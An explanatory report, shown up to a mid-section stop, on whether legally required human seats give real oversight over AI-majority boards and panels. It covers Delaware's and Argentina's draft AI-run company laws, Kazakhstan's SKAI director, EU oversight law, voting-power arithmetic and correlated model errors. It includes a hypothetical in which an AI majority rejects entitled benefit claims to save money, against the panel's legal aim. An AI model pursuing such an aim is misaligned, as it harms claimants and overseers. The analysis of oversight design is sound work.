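# Whether required human seats keep oversight real when humans are outnumbered and junior

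## Where humans are required beside AI decision-makers

A required human seat is a place that a human must hold, under a law, charter or other rule, in a decision-making body such as a company board, a tribunal, or a committee that grants loans or licences. AI systems now make some of the decisions in a few such bodies, and governments have begun to draft laws for companies in which AI systems would make nearly all of them. A human in a required seat is outnumbered when the body has an AI majority, meaning that AI systems together hold most of its votes or make most of its decisions.

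People who argue for these seats usually hope for scrutiny, meaning that someone examines a proposed decision and has a real chance of finding a fault and getting the decision stopped or changed. Data-protection law already has tests of whether a person's involvement in an automated decision is meaningful. The seat may instead become a legitimating formality, which makes decisions look supervised while having almost no effect on them. Some critics add that it gives an institution somebody to blame. The outcome depends first on what the rule requires the person to do, and then on other factors, including how many humans there are, how senior they are and what they can see.

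### Voting, signing and answering for the result

Rules that require a human ask for quite different things.

Some requirements create a voting seat for a human, who is a full member of the body, takes part in its discussions, and has an equal vote. This member can object, but cannot stop a decision without persuading others unless the other members are almost evenly split.

Other rules create a signing seat, whose holder may have no part in the discussion but must sign or approve a decision before it takes effect. On paper this is far stronger than a vote, since one refusal blocks the decision however many members favour it. That power may be limited in practice. The rule may cover only a few formal acts, or the signatory may see the finished document without the reasoning behind it. An employer may also be able to replace a signatory who refuses too often.

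A liability seat only makes someone answerable for what the body does. If the body does harm or runs up debts, the holder pays, or at least a court knows whom to summon, but the holder may have no say in the body's decisions. Liability can reasonably be expected to encourage scrutiny, because a holder who could lose a house will want to know what the body is doing. That scrutiny helps only if the holder can discover a problem in time and has some means of stopping it.

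One person can hold all three seats at once. An ordinary company director votes at board meetings, signs documents and owes duties that a court can enforce. Treating "a human is required" as a single safeguard causes problems, because a rule can fit that description while giving the human only liability, without a vote or the power to sign.

### The British minimum of one

In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human rather than another company. Bana and Julka (2026) cite this rule in *The rise of AI board members*, a survey for the International Bar Association, as an example of a principle that holds in most jurisdictions. Under this principle, directors must be human and cannot hand over their duties of care and loyalty to an AI system, however much it informs the board. They write that AI may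 advise or observe, but that people keep the authority to decide.

The British rule creates a voting seat with liability attached, but it requires only one human director, however large the board. At present this matters little, because the AI systems in British boardrooms are tools and advisers. If Parliament ever admitted AI systems as directors, however, a board of eight AI systems and one human would meet the requirement. Other parts of company law would partly help, because directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and a court can hold a passive director to account. Those duties would give the lone human a reason to object, but the AI directors could still outvote that person.

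### Delaware's single member

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so its company law matters well beyond the state. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its manager would be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that takes decisions and acts on them "without routine human supervision or intervention". Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, gives the example of a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna already decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the draft in the legislature.

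Each AIC has exactly one member, roughly its owner. The chapter on AICs allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. Under a separate chapter, however, AICs would exist for use in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised 30-month trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its laws. Only an "entity" may apply to join, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. The member of an AIC in the trial would therefore be another company or similar body, and the human would be its "member representative", an individual whom the member designates to act on its behalf. The draft requires this person's contact details and consent to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, but it sets no qualifications for the post and places no duty of care on the representative personally.

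Most of the member's obligations are financial. It must contribute enough cash at the start to capitalise the company adequately, and add more whenever necessary. It also owes the company duties of loyalty and care, and must record its own actions in signed documents. If the company loses its AI manager, the member must run the business until it designates a new one, which it must do within 30 days.

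None of this amounts to a duty to review what the AI manager decides. The means for a review do exist: the manager must document every action it takes, and the member may look at any record the company keeps. The member can also change the agent's training and abilities, or dissolve the company altogether. What the draft does not contain is anything in between, such as a right to refuse one contract or reverse one dismissal. It is doubtful whether a member could add such a right by private agreement, because the company's operating agreement may not vary the section that puts the AI agent in charge of the business. (The same section tells the manager to comply with the operating agreement, so a lawyer could argue the point either way.)

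A court might interpret the member's duty of care to include some obligation to keep watch, but that obligation would be awkward to enforce. Only the member may sue in the company's name, so while the company is running, the member is both the party that owes the duty and the one best placed to enforce it.

Liability gives the member only a limited reason to pay attention. As long as the AIC has adequate capital, the member is not liable for the AIC's actions merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. A careful member would therefore check that the company stays within that purpose. But a foolish or unfair decision within it would cost the member only its investment and whatever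 it had to add to keep the company adequately funded.

State officials hold the stronger powers. A Sandbox Committee with ten voting members, among them the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide which applicants to admit and which laws to waive for them. An agency could block the waiver of any rule it administers. The Secretary of State or a designee, as Sandbox Administrator, could demand records at any time. On reasonable grounds, the Administrator could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved. The grounds are broad and include conduct harmful to the interests of the state or its residents. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to shut the agent down. The trial's reach is narrow, since an AIC may offer its service only to other entities, not to private individuals.

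These powers over a company are suited to dealing with one that has gone badly wrong, but much less to catching one bad decision among thousands. The officials would learn of trouble mainly from the participant's own reports, from complaints, or from records they had thought to request. Outsiders could add little because, as Quinn stresses, the bill exempts many of the records submitted to regulators from Delaware's freedom-of-information law.

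The plan has drawn opposition in Washington. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on it. A press release carried by Targeted News Service announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency" in the initiative. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer wanted details of safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the liability shield was too generous and poorly justified. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, head of the company Norm Ai, have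 jointly argued for the plan. Supporters argue that a legal identity would make an autonomous system's actions traceable and give injured parties an entity to sue.

Most of this dispute concerns who pays afterwards. Whether the answer is generous or strict, the member's position inside the company would stay much the same. In the terms used above, Delaware's member holds a liability seat with a low ceiling and the power to shut down the whole company.

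### Argentina's representative and promoter

Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run and which could sign contracts and hold assets without any human shareholders. The draft still requires people in two roles, according to legal analyses that Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*. Even the most autonomous format, a company recorded on a blockchain, would need a human legal representative to bind it whenever the law requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

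The bill splits the signing and liability roles, which a director normally combines, between two people. The representative has a signing seat, but only for acts that require a human signature. A company that trades by automated contract might go for months without needing one, and the representative would have no occasion to object to anything in that time. The promoter has a liability seat, and a much harsher one than Delaware's. Unlimited liability should make anyone think hard before founding such a company, but it attaches at formation, before the AI system has decided anything, so it does more to screen founders than to check later decisions.

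The Delaware and Argentine drafts would both give a person a peripheral role in the company, without a vote among the AI members, and leave routine decisions to software.

### The reverse case in Kazakhstan

Humans outnumber the AI system seven to one on the best-documented board where both vote, that of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The fund is a state holding company that controls much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and electricity business. Its *Board of Directors* page lists seven humans, including the prime minister as chair, and SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), which joined on 26 September 2025. Bana and Julka describe SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, but the fund's page lists only four members, all human, as independent directors and lists SKAI as a member.

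Little is public about what SKAI does in board meetings. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, it has taken part in six since its launch, in a year when the board held 21 meetings and considered 79 matters. It runs on a language model called AlemLLM and analyses regulations, other documents from the fund's history and the board's decisions since 2008, which the report presents as a way to make better-informed decisions. The report's entry on SKAI does not cover how the system voted, whether it ever opposed the human members, or whether any of them changed their minds because of it. The six meetings show that a board can keep working with an AI member, but they are no evidence about influence in either direction.

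The board may also have changed since the fund drew up its list. On 11 November 2026, investigators detained the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, one of the seven humans, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports that a successor took over on 1 December and that the president has ordered plans for an overhaul within a month.

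Other boardrooms also have one AI system among people, usually with less power than SKAI. Bana and Julka mention Vital, which a Hong Kong venture capital fund appointed in 2014 and which gained a vote on investments. Aiden Insight, at the International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, is an observer without a vote. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has a virtual adviser, and Lloyds Banking Group is running a pilot.

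Bodies in which AI systems hold most of the votes and humans hold the rest are still rare, so researchers have no large set of records to search for bad decisions that the humans caught or missed. Most of the evidence comes from human groups in which some members were few or junior, and from laboratory experiments that put people among AI systems. Findings that depend only on the arithmetic of voting should carry over well, because the arithmetic is the same whoever casts the votes. Findings about embarrassment, loyalty or fear of a superior are less certain to carry over, since a person may mind disagreeing with seven computer programs less than with seven colleagues, or may trust the programs more.

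### A panel of nine

Suppose a government agency pays housing and disability benefits, and anyone it refuses can appeal to a panel with nine seats. Each seat has one vote, and five votes decide an appeal. AI systems hold seven of the seats. The law requires humans in the other two, and the agency fills them with caseworkers it hired a few months ago.

The caseworkers are junior to the officials who chose the AI systems, and those officials will decide whether to keep the caseworkers on after probation. The caseworkers have also handled few appeals, and they know less about each case than the AI members do. The AI members have processed the entire file and thousands of earlier rulings, while the caseworkers have a summary and perhaps twenty minutes.

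Suppose a woman appeals after the agency stops her housing benefit because a payroll database shows that she has a second job. The seven AI members find the match convincing and are ready to uphold the decision. One of the caseworkers opens the payslip itself and sees that the date of birth is wrong. The job seems to belong to another woman of the same name.

The caseworker can speak and vote. If her human colleague agrees with her and no AI member does, they lose by seven to two, and the woman loses her rent money. To win, the two of them must persuade three of the seven AI members. If the law had given the caseworker a signing seat, she could decline to sign, and the decision to refuse the woman's claim would go no further until somebody had looked at the payslip. If it had given her only a liability seat, she might have to answer a year later for a mistake that she had no power to prevent.

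She could also be wrong. The date on the payslip may be a clerk's typing error, and the second job may be real. In that case her objection delays a correct decision, and other people wait longer for their appeals.

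## What counts as real scrutiny

It makes sense to judge scrutiny by its effect on decisions. A member provides it to the extent that their involvement stops or changes bad decisions that would otherwise have gone through. A caseworker who spots a wrong date of birth, speaks up and loses by seven votes to two has done her job well, but the woman who appealed is no better off than if nobody had noticed the error.

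The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes much the same view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves a system's decisions, and "effective" when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

This definition may be slightly unfair to some members, because their presence can improve outcomes in ways nobody sees. For instance, engineers might test an AI system more carefully because they know a person will read its decisions. That effect would be hard to measure.

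### Presence, representation and accountability

Having a human present does little to guarantee real scrutiny. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver on board. As the EDPS recounts, investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber's system did too little to make sure she paid attention.

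A representative speaks for a group of people, such as tenants or employees. The EDPS recommends involving workers' representatives and affected communities when an organisation designs and introduces an automated system, and they may know things that are not in the files. But a tenants' delegate may be unable to check a calculation and so miss a mistake that an auditor who represents nobody could find. The caseworkers on the benefits panel do not represent claimants, since nobody chose them for that purpose and being human does not make them representatives.

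Someone can be held accountable for a decision they had no say in, as in a liability seat. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight of drones, explains that moral responsibility usually requires a person to have helped cause the outcome and understood the situation well enough. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

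### Notice, speak, change

To stop a bad decision, a member has to notice the fault, speak about it, and get the decision changed. If any of these steps fails, the decision goes through, so the chance of success is a product:

chance of stopping a bad decision = notice × speak × change

"Notice" is the chance that the member sees the fault in a bad decision. "Speak" is the chance that a member who has seen a fault raises it, and "change" is the chance that the body then stops or alters the decision.

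Suppose a member notices half of all faults, speaks up about 40% of those, and persuades the body one time in five. This member stops only 4% of bad decisions (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04). The numbers are illustrative, but they show how moderate obstacles can combine into almost complete failure. Training can only partly fix this, because even a member who noticed every fault and always spoke up would stop only 20% of bad decisions.

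A second, independent member with the same chances raises the share of bad decisions stopped from 4% to about 8%. Each member fails 96% of the time, so both fail 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, of the time. Giving a single member a veto helps more, because it sets the last factor to 1 and the member then stops 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 20% of bad decisions. Without a veto, it would take six independent members to do as well.

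Two members who think alike are not independent. If the same office trained them and they read the same summary, they will probably miss many of the same faults. If one succeeds exactly when the other does, the second member adds nothing and the figure stays at 4%. But a body may find two people who object together harder to ignore than one, which would raise both members' chances of bringing about a change.

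Institutions can protect independence to some extent. The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. One person can review what the other has already decided, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's view. Separate judgments keep the first opinion from influencing the second, but they cannot help if both people have learned to overlook the same problems.

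The EDPS paper gives examples of how each step can fail. In a breast-screening experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and they often missed errors they had the expertise to notice.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had good reason to keep quiet when they saw a mistake. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or prohibited overrides.

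In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so any member who noticed a problem could change the result only by persuasion.

Other accounts of oversight divide the work similarly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring (finding signs of trouble) from intervention (having the opportunity and resources to act on them). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions: causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An operator with an override button can correct a fault as soon as they notice it, but a committee member must first speak up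 in front of colleagues and needs fitting intentions strong enough to do so.

### The cost of wrong objections

The formula gives only the catch rate, the share of bad decisions that a member stops. A member who objected to everything would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless, so the catch rate has to be read alongside the false objection rate, the share of good decisions that the member wrongly stops.

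Good decisions go through the same three steps. Suppose a body makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them bad, and the member from the earlier example wrongly suspects a fault in 5% of the good ones. With a veto, this member stops 10 bad decisions and 19 good ones. Without a veto, if the body accepts one objection in five whether or not it is sound, the member stops 2 bad decisions and about 4 good ones. The veto increases both numbers by the same factor.

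Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Nineteen short delays may be worth accepting to protect ten families' rent. The trade-off improves if the member gets better at telling good decisions from bad, or if the body learns to accept sound objections more often than mistaken ones. That filtering is an advantage of persuasion over a veto.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review other systems' recommendations, uses signal detection theory to make a related distinction between an overseer's sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is the amount of evidence the overseer needs before it rejects something. An overseer can catch more errors by lowering its criterion, without getting any better at recognising them. A required human who starts objecting more often may have done the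 same.

### Facts, shared errors and aims

The examples so far have not been sorted by kind of fault. The case for a human member depends heavily on whether the fault is a single factual error, an error all the AI members share, or a problem with the body's aims.

The payslip with the wrong date of birth is a single factual error. AI members will usually be better at finding such errors, since they can compare every document in a file without getting tired. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an "impossible task", since the operator cannot follow each step in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. A person may still find a factual error by looking outside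 the file, for example by phoning the employer, but this is a weak reason for a permanent human seat if an AI system can make the call too.

AI members that run on the same model, learned from the same data or follow the same instructions may all make the same mistake, and counting their votes will not reveal it.

Suppose each of seven AI members would catch 950 of 1,000 faulty decisions. If each missed a random 50, hardly any fault would get past all seven. But if they all miss the same 50, the other six members add nothing to the first. Now add a human who notices only 200 of the 1,000 faults, at the same rate among those the AI members catch and those they miss. This person catches far fewer faults than any AI member, but notices 10 that all the AI members missed.

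The argument depends on that even spread. The faults that seven AI systems miss may be the very ones that are too hard for a newly hired caseworker, who might then find none of them. A human who works from a summary written by one of the AI members may also repeat its mistakes. The person needs to make different mistakes from the AI systems, and being human does not ensure this. A differently trained AI system might serve the same purpose, perhaps better.

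A human who notices a shared error may still find it difficult to get the decision changed. A payslip is evidence that the AI members can check, but with a shared error the human may have to persuade seven members who agree with one another and have the same reason to think the objection is mistaken.

The last kind of scrutiny is checking whether the body is pursuing the right aim. An AI majority might calculate flawlessly which appeals to reject to save the most money, even though the law tells the panel to pay everyone who is entitled. More skill at this calculation would only make the panel's decisions worse. A less skilled human can help here, because a person can notice that the panel has the wrong aim without being better than the AI members at achieving it.

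An example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows the difference between checking facts and questioning aims. The maker of a recruitment system sets a minimum selection rate for minority groups as its test of fairness. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it is much less clear whether a difference of one person shows unfairness, or whether the employer's human overseer has to accept the maker's test.

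People may not question aims even when they have the opportunity. The EDPS cites field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported incomes and often issued debt notices where the two differed. The staff responsible for checking could in theory override the system, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

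Holding a human seat also doesn't entitle someone to choose the panel's aims. The legislature sets the aims of a benefits panel, and a caseworker who overrode the law out of sympathy would be making a false objection. The caseworker should instead point out when the panel has drifted from its legal purpose. If the AI members are following their instructions, though, arguing with them may be pointless, and the objection will have to reach whoever wrote the instructions.

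### The legal tests in Europe

European law covers noticing and changing fairly well but barely covers speaking. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, which helps them notice faults. They must also be able to override or disregard the output and stop the system, which lets them change the outcome. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them (DLA Piper, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, 2026).

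An outnumbered vote fits badly with Article 14, because a caseworker who loses seven to two has not been able to override anything. The agency could answer that the real overseer is a manager with the power to suspend the panel, and that the article's requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". But then the two human seats would not be what satisfies the law.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them in effect has a veto. If each person would let 80% of false matches through, as in the illustration above, two people deciding independently would stop 36% of them.

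The two people may not be very independent, because the Act's recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published that July, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

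Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. These decisions still require safeguards, which in the case of contract or consent include the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision.

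An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by adding a person who approves whatever the computer produces. DLA Piper notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has consistently stressed that human involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The person needs competence mainly to notice errors, and authority mainly to correct them. Someone who routinely applies automated results without influencing them does not meet this standard.

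A body with an AI majority could have trouble meeting this test. If a panel has two human caseworkers and seven AI members, the caseworkers have authority to object, but arguably none to change the decision, because the AI members can always outvote them. A court might conclude that the panel's decisions are still solely automated. The agency would reply that the humans take part in the discussion and sometimes persuade the other members, and its case would be much stronger if it could show how often that happens.

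The EU's Court of Justice has shown it will look beyond the formal division of labour. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors behind it or their weights. It argued that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

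The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case said that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to do so.

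As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of that factual finding about refusals. The judgment sets no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, so it gives no simple threshold for judging a human reviewer. Frequent agreement is ambiguous in any case, because, as DLA Piper notes, very few overrides may mean an excellent system or people who rely on it too much. For example, an audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

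Article 22 may change because the EU is revising the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states no longer included a proposal to weaken the article. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the other EU institutions would follow.

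### Measuring each step

The EDPS followed up in May 2026 with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions. It partly addresses the gap around speaking up by recommending that operators have the authority to halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal". It also recommends tracking error-detection rates and overrides, and regularly planting anomalies to see whether people respond. Airport security already does this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray screens staff are watching.

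*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For the benefits panel, an experiment could be fairly simple. The agency could mix 100 invented files with known faults into the real ones and ask each caseworker to write down any doubts before the discussion. If a caseworker noted 50 of the faults and raised 20 of those, and the panel changed 4 decisions in response, the values would be 0.5 for notice, 0.4 for speak and 0.2 for change. The agency could measure the false objection rate by including invented files without faults.

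Such a test works best for single factual errors, where the case for including a human is weakest. An error that all the AI members share is harder to plant, because the agency would first have to know about it. A dispute over aims may have no correct answer to score against.

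## What an outnumbered vote can change

A vote is pivotal if switching it would change the outcome. A member whose vote isn't pivotal can stop a bad decision only by persuading others, so the "change" step depends partly on how many votes each side has.

Suppose the nine members of the benefits panel vote on whether to uphold the agency's refusal of a claim. It takes five yes votes to uphold the refusal. With fewer, the claimant gets her money. The two caseworkers vote together. If five or more AI members vote yes, the refusal stands however the caseworkers vote. If two or fewer vote yes, the refusal is overturned, because the caseworkers could bring the total to four at most. The caseworkers are therefore pivotal only when three or four AI members vote yes.

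How often the caseworkers' votes decide the outcome depends on how the AI members vote. Suppose first that each AI member votes yes with probability one half, independently of the others. The seven AI members can then vote in 2⁷ = 128 equally likely ways. Exactly three vote yes in 35 of these, and exactly four in another 35, so the caseworkers decide the outcome in 70 of the 128 cases, or about 55%.

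AI members that have read the same file will seldom behave like coins. If each votes yes with probability 0.9, still independently, the sums are:

three yes votes: 35 × 0.9³ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.26%

four yes votes: 35 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1³ ≈ 2.30%

The caseworkers are now pivotal in about 2.6% of cases. If all seven AI members always vote alike, they cast either zero or seven yes votes, and the caseworkers are never pivotal.

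A low figure can be harmless. If the seven AI members each miss 5% of bad refusals, as in the earlier example of shared errors, but miss them independently, four or more will miss the same one only about once in 5,000 bad refusals. In nearly all of those cases exactly four miss it, so two alert caseworkers could still stop it. They could not stop a refusal that all seven miss. Block voting, where members vote alike by agreement or because they share a model, data or instructions, therefore makes bad majorities more common and leaves the humans unable to outvote them.

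### Seats without voting power

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, although *Voting in the European Union* points out that Lionel Penrose had already defined it in 1946. A member's index is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that member's vote would decide the result. One caseworker has eight colleagues, who can vote in 256 ways. The caseworker's vote decides the result in the 70 cases where they split four to four, which gives an index of 27%. Each AI member has the same index, so by this measure all nine seats have equal power.

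If the seven AI members vote as a single block with seven votes, the refusal stands when the block votes yes and has at most two votes when it votes no. A caseworker's vote never changes the outcome, so her index is zero and the block's is 100%.

In a well-known case of an outnumbered vote, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had four each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on proposals from the European Commission, which needed 12 votes to pass. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so no combination of them could add up to exactly 11. Decisions that did not require a Commission proposal also needed the support of four of the six countries. On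 those, Luxembourg could cast the deciding vote, because the three large countries had 12 votes between them but still needed a fourth country.

The index equals a member's chance of being pivotal only if members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, according to *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022). Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, extended it to teams whose votes are correlated, such as parties in the US Senate. The ordinary index therefore measures the power that the voting rule gives a required human seat, but the seat's chance of changing an outcome in practice also depends on how similarly the other members vote.

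A voting bloc with five of the nine seats is enough to leave the caseworkers powerless. If five AI members run on one model and two on another, the five decide every vote. If the split is four and three, neither model has a majority, and the caseworkers decide the outcome whenever the two models disagree. An agency's purchasing department could therefore change how much power the caseworkers have through its choice of models, without anyone amending the law.

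A block of seven copies of one model might at least be easier to persuade, since an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the rest. But if the argument fails with one copy, trying it on the others probably won't help.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers would help a good deal if different models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate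 models, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

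Researchers often convert such correlations into a number of "effective" votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n members whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

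Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items. But the nine models were worth only 2.0 votes on a different test with fixed answers. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula summarises how much independent information a panel has lost and does not predict how accurate its majority will be. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts was worth about 2.6 votes but still beat every one of its members.

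Running one model several times adds very little. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00. It was about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. (They estimated correlations in an underlying score, which run higher than correlations between the errors themselves, so their figures are not comparable with Kohli's.) In their model, a large committee does not approach perfect accuracy as independent voters would. Its error rate falls towards

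Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √r)

where p is one member's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, one member is wrong 20% of the time and an infinitely large committee is still wrong about 14% of the time.

In law, a field closer to the benefits panel, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions some model had the right answer but was outvoted, as a human with a minority view could be.

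These measurements allow a rough estimate of how much the four-to-three split helps. Suppose each of two models misses 50 of 1,000 bad refusals. If their errors were independent, both would miss only two or three, and they would disagree on 95, which the caseworkers would then decide. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 29 and they would disagree on about 42. If one model held all seven seats, the caseworkers could not change the result on any of the 50 it missed. A second model is therefore well worth having, although both models would still miss more than half of those 50.

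Weaker models can add more independence than another leading one. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A junior human may affect a panel in much the same way as the smaller models, by adding a different view but a less accurate vote. Which of these matters more will vary with the task.

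The caseworkers may be able to tell when the AI members are too alike, but only by comparing many votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) stress in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Seven independent members, each right 90% of the time, would all agree on only about 48% of cases. If the seven AI members agree on nearly everything for months, either the cases are easy or the members' judgments are far from independent.

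### RAND's count of coalitions

The research organisation RAND has proposed a way to track such losses of influence. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe decision-making in terms of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, an idea that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On the benefits panel, any five members are decisive, and every group of exactly five is minimal.

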